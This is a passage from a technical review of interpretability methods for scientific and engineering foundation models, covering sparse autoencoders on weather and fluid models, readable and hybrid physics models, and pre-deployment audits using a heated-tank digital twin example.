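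They also mapped where the top features were active in three simulations with different viscosity and diffusion. In the reference simulation, one feature was active on the right side of a channel between layers of fluid, with a diagonal stripe that moved and then faded. Another covered the centre of the channel, but in a less viscous flow it disappeared after the earliest snapshot. The top ten features, ranked across all the simulations, looked very similar in these two flows at time step 15, but not at later steps. The third simulation showed hardly any pattern. A feature's role could change completely from one step to the next, and similar whorls did not reliably activate the same features.

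The resemblance at step 15 may mean little, because both flows are still mostly straight columns then, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network.

The paper's clearest finding came from Walrus's output. After a single step, the error was invisible to the eye, but the energy spectrum differed systematically from the numerical solver's. Walrus put too little energy into medium-sized structures (wavenumbers of about 8 to 15) and too much into smaller ones. The paper first interprets this as too much small-scale structure, but later says that Walrus may smooth the flow too much and that neither description fits every setting. Each prediction started from the solver's own fields, so these errors could not build up as they might in a forecast that runs on its own output.

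The abstract links some of these errors to changes in feature use, but the results section says the relationship remains unclear. An engineer with a solver could find the errors without an SAE.

### Why shuffling is too weak a test

Shuffling destroys a curve's smoothness, so the threshold of 0.30 describes curves that vary randomly from step to step. Enstrophy in this flow falls as viscosity damps the motion. If it falls at every step, any feature whose total strength also falls at every step will have a rank correlation of 1 with it, whatever the feature represents. A feature that only tracked time would therefore easily exceed the threshold.

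Even without a shared trend, smooth curves often correlate by accident. Take two unrelated AR(1) series of 200 steps, each with a multiple φ of 0.95. Their correlation typically differs from zero by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\cdot\frac{1 + 0.95^2}{1 - 0.95^2}} \approx 0.31.$$

If one series is shuffled first, the figure is only about 0.07. A fair 99% threshold for such series would be around 0.7, but shuffling would give a threshold of about 0.17. Many of the features that passed in Walrus would probably fail a test that accounted for the smoothness of the data.

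The paper contains a hint of this. In a second ranking, apparently by how fast enstrophy was changing, the best correlation was 0.50 and the threshold 0.48, so almost nothing passed. (Shuffling should give about the same threshold for any series of the same length, and the paper doesn't explain the rise from 0.30.)

A better control would compare each feature with the enstrophy of a different simulation. That enstrophy declines just as smoothly, so a feature that only tracked time would match it about as well as it matches the enstrophy of its own simulation. A second control would measure whether the feature is strong where the vorticity is strong at a given moment. The paper overlays maps of the two, but readers have to judge the match by eye.

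A stricter test could strengthen or weaken the case for readable features. The weak ranking may have picked the wrong features to map, and better ones may be among the thousands that nobody examined.

The tank has the same problem, because fouling builds up slowly. A feature that tracked the days since the last cleaning would correlate closely with UA. The engineer could tell the two apart with a history in which the wall fouled unusually fast.

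### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, reached a more favourable conclusion about GraphCast, DeepMind's 36.7-million-weight weather model. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 connected points, each with an activation of 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on layer 8 of the model's 16 layers, using 40 years of weather data and about 2.4 billion activations. Their main results come from an SAE with 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at a time.

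For tropical cyclones, the researchers could compare features with maps on which people had marked the storms. A small classifier predicted from one feature's strength whether a point lay inside a cyclone, as only about one point in 10,000 did. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are correct with the share of cyclone points that are flagged. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best single number in the raw activations scored 0.01. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.48 would mean that each was 48%.

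The feature would make a poor cyclone alarm, but its score is far better evidence than a correlation between two totals, because the feature has to be active in the right place at the right time. It followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single raw number already scored 0.30, close to the better SAE features. No feature in any of the SAEs scored above 0.1 for atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary pressure pattern stops weather systems from moving through.

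MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature during ten-day forecasts of Ida. At each forecast step, they multiplied its strength by a fixed factor and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Raising the feature by 5% or 10% made the storm stronger, and lowering it made the storm weaker. Raising it by 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm, but at the other settings Ida kept roughly its usual path. Every other cyclone they tested responded similarly.

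They also checked whether the altered forecasts obeyed physical laws, which the steering experiments on Walrus had not done. Over the globe, the forecasts approximately conserved mass and kept air pressure in balance with the weight of the air above. Moderate changes to the feature also preserved the balance of forces around Ida's eye. In FourCastNet's forecasts, that balance had failed near the storm's centre.

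The feature therefore affects the strength of forecast storms, and the layers after it turn the change into fairly consistent weather. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that this may reflect the model's ability to repair an altered activation more than its concept of a cyclone. They don't report scaling another feature that was equally active in the storm, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to this one.

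### Surrogates for flow around a cylinder

Two studies by overlapping teams examined MeshGraphNet, a much smaller network that predicts how a fluid moves past a cylinder. Such a network is called a surrogate because it stands in for a slower solver.

In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn a fluid-dynamics surrogate's 128-number activations into 1,024 features. They measured how well the points where the most prominent features were active matched the points with the highest vorticity. The two best ways of choosing prominent features gave an F1 score of 0.60. A third gave 0.55, the same as ranking points by the length of the raw activation vector. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, scored 0.49, and random points scored 0.09. The SAE's advantage over ranking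 by activation length was therefore small, and Hu and Liu did not test whether the network used the features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization in Graph-Based CFD Surrogates*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) intervened on a surrogate's features to address a problem that matters for digital twins, in which the surrogate predicts the right vortices at the wrong time. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair to shift the oscillation in time.

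With SAE features, this closed 26.1% of the gap in squared error between the forecast and its target, compared with 16.0% for PCA and 4.1% for the raw activations. Among the simpler edits, multiplying features by a fixed factor more than doubled the squared error, holding them at a fixed value was even worse, and adding a constant had no effect. The kind of edit that worked on GraphCast's cyclone feature can evidently fail on a feature that oscillates.

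The percentages overstate the practical result. The target was the surrogate's own forecast shifted by eight frames, so anyone could have matched it exactly by relabelling the times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their settings on the same simulated flow they used for the final score. The SAE's 1,024 features also gave them about 524,000 possible pairs to choose from, compared with about 8,100 for the 128 principal components. A control with 1,024 random directions would have shown how much this extra choice helped.

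### Networks trained on a known equation

A physics-informed neural network learns to solve one known equation. It takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution at that point, and its training loss grows when the output violates the equation. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on the last hidden layer of small physics-informed networks covering six problems. They compared the SAE features with physical quantities, such as gradients and wave amplitudes, calculated from independent solutions. The best correlation for each problem was between 0.69 and 0.95.

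The highest correlation, 0.951, came from a network whose solution had an error of 95%. The problem was a wave moving at speed 30, and the feature matched x − 30t, which identifies a point on the moving wave. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network had captured the equation's basic invariant even though it could not solve the equation. But the feature may have tracked only time, which is one of the network's two inputs, because the factor of 30 makes x − 30t depend almost entirely on t. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, the correlation between t and x − 30t is 0.998, ignoring the sign.

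They also removed single features and mapped how the output changed. But the output of these networks is just a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so removing feature k changes it by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = f_k(x,t)\,\big(w_{\text{out}} \cdot d_k\big).$$

The term in brackets is the same everywhere, so the map of the feature's effect is a rescaled map of the feature itself and cannot add much to the earlier correlation. This rescaling also explains why removing an SAE feature had a more concentrated effect than removing a principal component, since a sparse feature is already zero over much of the domain.

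As a control, Patil and colleagues removed other features with a similar average strength. By the paper's definition, a negative score means that the physically matched feature had a more concentrated effect than the controls. The scores were slightly negative on two problems and positive on four, so the controls had the more concentrated effect on most problems. Patil and colleagues nevertheless present the positive scores as a success.

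### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Activation and features | How the researchers chose features | Controls | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Sonnewald | 2,816 numbers; 22,528 features, 32 active | Rank correlation with total enstrophy | Shuffled time steps | None |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | 512 numbers; 4,096 features, 32 active | Match with labelled storm maps | Single raw numbers; an untrained GraphCast | Scaled one feature halfway through the network and checked physical balances |
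| Hu and Liu | 128 numbers; 1,024 features | Strength and variability | Activation length, PCA, random points | None |
| Hu and colleagues | 128 numbers; 1,024 features, about 127 active | Pairs oscillating a quarter-cycle apart | PCA, raw activations | Rotated pairs in one simulated flow |
| Patil and colleagues | 128 numbers; 512 features, 77 to 141 active | Correlation with reference solutions | Shuffled positions; features of similar strength | Removed features just before the output |

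Walrus's features may be harder to read because it has about 35 times as many weights as GraphCast and learned nineteen kinds of physics instead of one. But its SAE was also trained on much less data. MacMillan and Ouellette needed at least 20 years of weather, or roughly 1.2 billion activations, before their reconstruction error levelled off. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used 112 simulations of up to 200 steps. If each of the 1,024 patches in a step supplied one activation, that makes about 23 million activations, each used five times in training. Some of the incoherence they found may therefore come from an undertrained SAE, and they say they can't rule out such artefacts.

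How readable the features are also depends on the phenomenon. A cyclone is compact, and people can agree on where it is. Total enstrophy is one number for a whole flow, and a shear flow rolls up gradually, without a clear point at which a vortex begins. GraphCast's features did no better than chance on atmospheric blocking, although it is also a labelled weather pattern.

In the smaller networks, the features were hardly sparse. Hu and colleagues report that about 127 of their 1,024 features (12%) were active at any point, and Patil and colleagues had between 77 and 141 active. Each activation in these networks holds only 128 numbers, so the SAE describes it with about as many active features as it has numbers.

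The Walrus and GraphCast studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. MacMillan and Ouellette found that at least one feature of GraphCast, a weather model, is readable and affects the forecast. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found that the top-ranked features in Walrus did not keep a stable meaning as a flow developed. One readable feature among 4,096 does not show that the rest are readable, including any that an auditor may need.

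### A different dictionary from each random seed

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a second run may produce different features. Patil and colleagues trained three SAEs on each network and paired the most similar directions from different runs. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.35, and only 1.5% of the pairs scored above 0.7. Pairs drawn from two sets of 512 random directions would average roughly 0.25, so the SAEs' directions matched only slightly better than chance.

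The three directions of the tank's twin show how this can happen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that SAEs rest on the assumption that each activation can be described in only one way as a combination of a few features. Training can find the three directions if the activations cluster along them. But if the activations point in all directions equally often, any three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct them equally well, and which three the engineer sees depends on the random seed.

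Patil and colleagues reply that the different dictionaries are equally valid, and that the concentration of a feature's effect stays stable even when the features don't. The table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33 for that concentration, so its stability is not obvious. Even if they are right, a safety case could hardly rely on a feature that disappears when somebody repeats the training. More reassuringly, MacMillan and Ouellette found that SAEs of several sizes had features that matched cyclones. They suspect that the larger SAEs split the cyclone feature into regional ones, such as separate features for hurricanes and typhoons.

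### Untrained networks and simple baselines

Features can also look meaningful in an untrained network, just as a probe can succeed on one. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) lists a paper on this problem in language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

MacMillan and Ouellette checked for this by training an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. This SAE's features also followed daily and seasonal cycles, but the strongest ones mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model seemed to follow the weather. They compared each model's 20 strongest features by eye and did not report how well the untrained model's features matched cyclones. That score would show how much of the 0.48 came from training.

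*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of language models, found that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat ordinary probes. None of the physics studies includes this comparison. For GraphCast, it would mean testing the best cyclone feature against a linear probe on all 512 numbers, using the same storm maps. The existing comparison with single numbers shows only that the cyclone pattern involves many of them.

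PCA can produce readable directions too. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, applied it to a smaller version of GraphCast. They found the main direction of variation in activations around the Sahel, a region with a sharp boundary between dry and moist air. Mapped over the whole globe, that direction followed humidity across Australia and the tropical oceans but became less accurate towards 50° latitude. This is not very surprising, because humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, and Tempest and colleagues present their examples as hypotheses for further work. Unlike an SAE, PCA gives the same result each time it is fitted to the same data.

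### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect method might leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic tasks and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests.

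Some of this ambiguity is harmless. One engineer might say that the twin finds the settled temperature by computing UA and dividing the heater power by it, while another might say that it computes the thermal resistance, 1/UA, and multiplies. Both accounts predict the same result for any change to the wall. The ambiguity would matter if one engineer said "UA" and the other said "days since the last cleaning", because the two accounts would predict different temperatures once the wall fouled at an unusual rate.

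Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. On that view, GraphCast's cyclone feature is useful even if another SAE would divide the activations differently. But the prediction has to hold in the conditions the safety case covers, and MacMillan and Ouellette tested the feature on cyclones, not on a kind of weather GraphCast had never seen.

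Comparisons with probes also favour the probe, because these comparisons test for a quantity that somebody has already named and labelled. If the engineer wants to know whether the twin tracks UA, a probe is the more direct tool. An SAE may be more valuable for finding features she did not think to look for. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow the extent of sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts, though they note that this is only a correlation and that a feature for cold polar seasons might look much the same. They also found features that follow the layout of GraphCast's mesh of points instead of the weather, and nobody would have trained a probe to find those.

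## Can a readable model replace or constrain the foundation model?

Attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders all try to recover something readable from a network that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should instead build a model they can read.

### Rudin's argument

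Rudin's main objection is that explanations of opaque models are unfaithful. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Their model depended on race, so they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the imitation could rely on race even if COMPAS does not. The same problem arose with the tank's two thermometers.

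This objection applies more to summaries of a model's behaviour, which are imitations of the model, than to direct tests. An engineer who changes the heater setting and compares the two forecasts is testing the network that the plant runs, although she learns only how it responds to that change.

Rudin also claims that using a readable model usually doesn't reduce accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. She also cites a model with three rules that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

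Her explanation, which she presents as a theory, is that a finite dataset usually allows many models of similar accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. When every record comes from a clean tank, however, the set also contains T = 20 + Q/2, which is as readable as the heat balance but ignores fouling.

### Turbulence, weather and images

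Rudin says her claim about accuracy holds "particularly when the data are structured", meaning that each input is meaningful on its own, such as an age or a heater setting. The tank's data are structured in this sense, but a single pixel or grid point means little by itself.

For images, she describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. However, these networks learn their own measure of similarity, so a person can see which head the network matched but not why the two heads scored as similar.

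Turbulent flow already has a readable model, the Navier–Stokes equations, but solving them in full takes too much computation. The number of grid points needed to capture every eddy grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. At Re = 100,000, a typical value for an industrial pipe, that is about 180 billion points. Engineers therefore solve averaged equations in which fitted terms represent the effects of the eddies. They can read these equations, but a network trained on detailed simulations may well be more accurate.

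In weather forecasting, FGN located most of the 2025 cyclones more accurately than a physics-based system, but physics-based models still did better on record-breaking extremes. For systems like these, a readable model may be less accurate in familiar conditions but more accurate in unfamiliar ones. Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, so it doesn't establish whether modeling turbulent flow requires one.

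### Distilling a network into a formula

One way to get a readable model is to train a network and then replace it with a formula. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of variables, constants and operators for a short formula that fits. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, divide the problem:

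1. Build a network whose parts match the structure of the system. For bodies that attract one another, they use a graph network. One part computes a message for each pair of bodies, and another turns the sum of the messages reaching a body into its acceleration.
2. Train the whole network, and limit how much information the messages can carry.
3. Search for a formula that matches each part.
4. Put the formulas in place of the parts and refit their constants to the data.

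If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for one at a time means checking two billion formulas rather than the 10¹⁸ pairs in a joint search.

Limiting the messages was essential. Cranmer and colleagues checked whether the most variable message components matched the true forces in eight kinds of simulation. R² never exceeded 0.036 with 100 unrestricted components, but was between 0.947 and 1 with only as many components as the simulation had spatial dimensions. Their search for force laws in the restricted networks recovered several, though it did not always succeed.

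They also tried a problem with no known formula, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists designed by hand. To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20% of clumps from the training data and repeated the procedure.

| Average error | Clumps like those in training | Denser clumps |
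|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was about 28% worse than the network on familiar clumps and 37% better on unfamiliar ones. This is the best direct evidence that a readable model can extrapolate better than the network it came from, although the evidence is from one simulated dataset. Even a short formula can be hard to understand. Cranmer and colleagues explain why nearby mass matters more than distant mass, but they leave other parts of the formula to a later study.

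Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network computes the acceleration of body i as

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \neq i} f(v_i, v_j, \mathbf{r}_{ij}),$$

where **r** is the displacement between two bodies, f is a small network, and v is a number that training adjusts for each body. Symbolic regression on f gave Newton's law of gravitation. After refitting, the values of v closely matched the true masses relative to the Sun's, and the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network had.

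The orbit transformer, by contrast, yielded a different wrong law for each sample. A likely reason for the difference is that Lemos and colleagues built much of the physics into their model. Dividing by v makes f a force and v a mass, as in Newton's second law. They also imposed Newton's third law, that the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, and trained the network on randomly rotated data. They don't claim that the search finds a uniquely correct equation.

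A time-series model such as Chronos has no part whose output has to be a heat loss. The engineer could still fit a formula to its forecasts, but the formula may not match the model everywhere. The quadratic twin nearly matches the heat balance on its own records, so a search for a short formula might well return T = 20 + 60/UA. At UA = 0.5, the twin's forecast is 30 °C lower than this formula's. The plant gets the right answer if it runs the formula, but if it keeps running the twin and files the formula as an explanation, the safety case describes a model that isn't in use.

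The preference for short formulas can also remove a rare fault. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest score

$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})},$$

where each change is measured from the next simpler candidate. Count every variable, constant and operator as one unit of complexity, and let F be 1 when the wall is fouled and 0 otherwise. Suppose fouling affects 360 of the year's 525,600 readings, as before, and that a formula without F is 30 °C too low on each of them.

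| Formula for the tank | Complexity | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = constant | 1 | 10 °C | – |
| T = 20 + Q/2 | 5 | 0.52 °C | 0.74 |
| T = 20 + Q/(2 − F) | 7 | 0.50 °C | 0.02 |

The search picks the formula that ignores fouling. The engineer can prevent this by giving it as many fouled readings as clean ones.

### Forcing the forecast through named quantities

A concept bottleneck keeps the network but makes it first compute quantities that people have named. A simple final layer, usually a weighted sum, then turns those quantities into the forecast. *OceanCBM* (Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald, 2026) uses this design to forecast how much heat the upper North Atlantic will hold one month ahead.

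Their network receives six months of ocean maps and produces five new ones. Four stand for known physical quantities, such as how strongly the water resists mixing and how sharply the current changes with depth. The fifth is a free map with no assigned meaning, for processes that the other four leave out. Training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{forecast}},$$

with λ falling from 0.8 to 0.2, so the network concentrates on the named quantities early and on the forecast later.

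The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy. The correlation between forecast and true departures from the monthly average was 0.912 to 0.921, depending on the season, compared with 0.913 to 0.922 for a network whose intermediate maps had no assigned meaning. The named maps were less accurate, with correlations of up to 0.81 for resistance to mixing but only 0.58 to 0.67 for the change of current with depth. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about 36% of the variation, so that map only loosely matches the quantity it is named after.

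Suri and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points. The copies forecast about equally well but gave the maps different weights, so an engineer would get a somewhat different explanation of the same forecast from each copy. The weights varied more between copies without the free map, and still more when none of the maps had an assigned meaning.

The main objection to bottlenecks is leakage, in which a quantity carries information that its name doesn't suggest. The free map is an obvious place for this to happen. Suri and colleagues point out that the forecast differs from the free map along the major currents, and that the differences reverse between winter and summer. The forecast is therefore not a copy of the free map, but the named maps' contribution remains unknown. Holding the free map at its average and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct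 test of that contribution.

Named quantities can also leak information, even when they look accurate. Suppose a bottleneck for the tank outputs the heater power, the rate of heat loss and the rate at which the contents store heat. Conservation of energy requires power − loss − storage = 0. Suppose the network also adds 0.1h kW to the power, where h is a signal between −1 and 1 that depends on the time of day. If h = 0.5 and the tank has settled at a heater power of 60 kW, the bottleneck outputs a power of 60.05 kW, a loss of 60 kW and storage of 0 kW. The final layer can recover h as 10 × (60.05 − 60 − 0) = 0.5, so the forecast can still depend on the time of day even though all three quantities are correct to within 0.1 kW.

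The engineer can test for this by replacing the reported quantities with their true values. If the forecasts get much worse, the network was using the small errors. She also needs true values for training, which for UA would probably mean simulated histories. A plant could put a bottleneck between a foundation model's activations and its output, but OceanCBM is an ordinary network trained from scratch, so its results don't show how well that would work.

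### Letting the foundation model estimate UA

The plant can also keep the heat balance and give the foundation model a smaller job, such as estimating UA:

1. The foundation model reads the last half hour of temperatures and heater settings, along with any other useful records, and returns a value for UA.
2. Ordinary software puts this value into the heat balance.
3. The heat balance forecasts the temperature.

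Suppose the oil is at 50 °C, the heater runs at 60 kW, and the foundation model estimates UA at 1 kW/K. The equation then forecasts 54 °C after a minute and eventually 80 °C. The engineer can compare the UA estimate with the design value of 2 kW/K and check it against the maintenance log, because UA should not recover unless someone has cleaned the wall. She can also enter UA = 0.5 kW/K to get a forecast for a badly fouled tank without needing such a tank's history. She doesn't need a probe or activation steering to find out whether the forecast uses UA, because the equation calculates the forecast from it.

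She can't see how the model arrived at its estimate. The estimate might depend on the spare thermometer, which was in use whenever the wall was fouled. If so, fitting that thermometer to a clean tank would make the model estimate UA as 1, and the equation would forecast a rise of 4 °C in the first minute. The actual temperature would stay at 50 °C, exposing the error. But if the heater has been off all night and the oil is at 20 °C, UA has no effect on the temperature, and a wrong estimate won't be noticeable until the heater is back on.

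Small errors in UA can also hide overheating. If UA is really 0.5 but the model returns 0.6, the equation forecasts a final temperature of exactly 120 °C, so the oil appears to stay within its limit when it actually overheats. The model should therefore return a range, and the plant should check the limit using the lowest plausible value of UA.

Medicine uses similar designs. *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) describes networks that estimate a patient's physiological parameters from clinical observations but keep the equations for the circulation. In another version, the network only supplies a first guess, and a conventional fitting procedure then adjusts the parameters to match the measurements. That seems safer, because a bad guess mostly just slows the fitting, though it can also leave the procedure stuck on a poor fit.

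For a tank this simple, the engineer could fit UA to the last half hour of readings herself. A foundation model is worth adding only if it does better than her fit, for example when the readings are noisy or have gaps.

### When the equation leaves something out

An explicit model can also be wrong. Suppose the wall has fouled, so UA is 1, and a stuck valve lets cooling water carry away 30 kW. With the heater at 60 kW, the oil settles at 50 °C, because 1 × (50 − 20) + 30 = 60. The heat balance has no term for cooling water, so the fitted UA is 60/30 = 2, and the wall looks clean. When someone repairs the valve, the oil heats to 80 °C.

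*Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) warns against treating the parameters that a network infers for such a model as the true ones. They are "effective" values that help with prediction. The value of 2 describes the tank and the stuck valve together.

One remedy is to let the network learn what the equation misses. *Bridging Data and Physics* (2025) keeps an existing physics-based model and trains a graph network only on the effects that the model does not represent. For the tank, this adds a correction r:

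$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - UA\,(T - 20) + r.$$

With the stuck valve, the right correction is r = −30 kW. But a flexible correction can make UA meaningless. If the engineer enters a wrong value, UA′, the network can learn r = (UA′ − UA)(T − 20), which cancels the mistake exactly. The forecasts are then right for any UA′, so she can't learn anything about the wall from its value. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models* describes a related problem, in which training leaves the physical part unused. Its remedy is to determine the physical part first, freeze it, and then train the correction.

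*HAPI-EP* (2026) combines both ideas in a proof of concept for the heart's electrical activity. A physiological model forms the core, a neural component corrects it, and another network estimates the parameters of both from a few observations. The paper claims that the parameters are theoretically identifiable, meaning that the data determine them if its assumptions hold. Engineers would have to check those assumptions for a plant, since no data collected at a constant 50 °C can distinguish a clean wall from a fouled one with a stuck valve.

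The engineer can also limit the correction, r. If r stays within 5 kW in either direction, it can shift the forecast by at most 5/UA, which is 2.5 °C for a clean wall and 10 °C when UA is 0.5. The engineer can state that bound in a safety case without explaining the network. The stuck valve would hold the correction at its limit, which could trigger an alarm.

| The foundation model supplies | What the engineer can check | What remains opaque |
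|---|---|---|
| An estimate of UA | Its value, its history and the forecast for any other UA | How the model got it from the readings |
| A correction to the heat balance | Its size in kilowatts and its effect on the forecast | Which physical process it represents |
| A separate capability, such as a cleaning date | The whole temperature forecast | Why the model chose that date |

*DNA* (2026), a proposal for industrial twins, suggests using learning to improve the explicit model and then deploying only that model. At the tank, a network's corrections might lead an engineer to find the stuck valve and add a term for cooling water to the explicit model. She could then switch the network off. Whichever design she chooses, the next engineer needs to know why each part is there. *An Exemplar of a Digital Twin in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) gives a format for recording these reasons and applies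 it to a fluid loop at CETIM, a French technical centre.

A readable UA also helps with decisions. To keep the oil below 120 °C, the heater power in kilowatts has to stay below 100 × UA, so an estimate of 0.5 means turning the heater down to less than 50 kW. Larger systems seldom have such a simple rule. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) finds that physical and causal explanations are still only weakly connected to real-time decisions, and that methods for turning explanations into decisions are lacking.

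### Giving the foundation model explicit inputs

Shen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models Need Digital Twin Representations*, propose almost the reverse arrangement. Instead of passing its estimate to an equation, the foundation model receives an explicit description of the system as its input. Most foundation models cut raw data into tokens, such as patches of an image, whether or not a patch corresponds to anything in the world. Shen and colleagues would first turn the data into a digital twin representation, made up of the objects, properties and relationships that matter for the task. They write the two steps as

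$$R = \Phi(P, S), \qquad T = \Theta(R).$$

P is the physical process, S the sensor data, R the representation, Θ the foundation model and T its output (not the temperature). Φ covers deciding what R should contain and extracting it from the data. For the tank, R might include an oil temperature of 54 °C, a heater power of 60 kW and a UA of 1 kW/K.

The engineer could then change UA from 1 to 2 in the input and see whether the output changed, which is much easier than finding and steering a direction in the activations. But she still couldn't see how Θ uses UA. The extraction step may also be opaque, because it may use neural networks. Shen and colleagues allow a network's activations to form part of the representation, and those parts would be no more readable than before. And if whoever designs R leaves out the cooling-water valve, the model may get no information that the valve is stuck.

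This position paper reports no new experiments and lists better interpretability as one of five assumptions. It cites earlier work in which such representations helped a model analyse unfamiliar surgical videos. It also acknowledges the opposing views that token-based models keep improving, that explicit representations take extra computation, and that people often reason without detailed physical models.

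### The price of a readable twin

Vergara would rather move away from explicit models for power grids, because engineers simplify them to make them solvable. They separate fast, slow and intermediate changes, model the ones they care about and ignore variation in the rest. A model for scheduling generators may therefore miss a voltage problem that the schedule causes. But he concedes that nobody yet knows how to build the physics into a foundation model that covers every timescale. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the network breaks a physical law. With too many penalties, the network may train badly or not at all. Unlike the tank's heat balance, which rules violations out, a penalty only makes them less likely.

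Rudin admits that readable models take more work and expertise to build. For an engineered system, much of that work may already be done because, as Ali and colleagues note, plants can sometimes reuse models from the design stage. Rudin suggests prohibiting opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. A plant could adopt the milder rule with little effort, but it would have to compare the models in conditions where they might disagree, such as heavy fouling.

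## How would an audit before deployment combine these methods?

Even if the plant keeps a heat balance beside its foundation model, someone has to decide how far to trust the network's part. An auditor can learn a good deal without access to the weights by running the twin and comparing its forecasts with measurements from the tank. Studying the activations takes more work, so it helps to know first how much testing can establish on its own.

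### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the twin fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but she can't claim anything lower. If one trial fails, she needs about 4,740 in total to make the same claim.

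One bad command in a thousand may be too many. A controller that sets the heater once a minute issues 525,600 commands a year, so at that rate about 525 would be bad.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the plant will use the twin. The tank's three fouling episodes count as roughly three trials, so a twin that handled all three correctly could still fail in up to 63% of fouling episodes. Simulation can supply thousands more episodes, but the bound then applies to the simulated tank rather than the real one.

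### Intervals from 999 past errors

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each forecast, whatever model produced it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version called split conformal prediction. With 999 calibration records and a 99% target, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 999 records that played no part in fine-tuning.
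2. Have the twin forecast each one, and note the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990, counting from the smallest.
4. Report every new forecast plus or minus that error.

If the 990th smallest of the 999 old errors is 1.2 °C, a forecast of 118 °C becomes a range from 116.8 to 119.2 °C. If the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new forecast's error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with the old ones. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case the range contains the true temperature.

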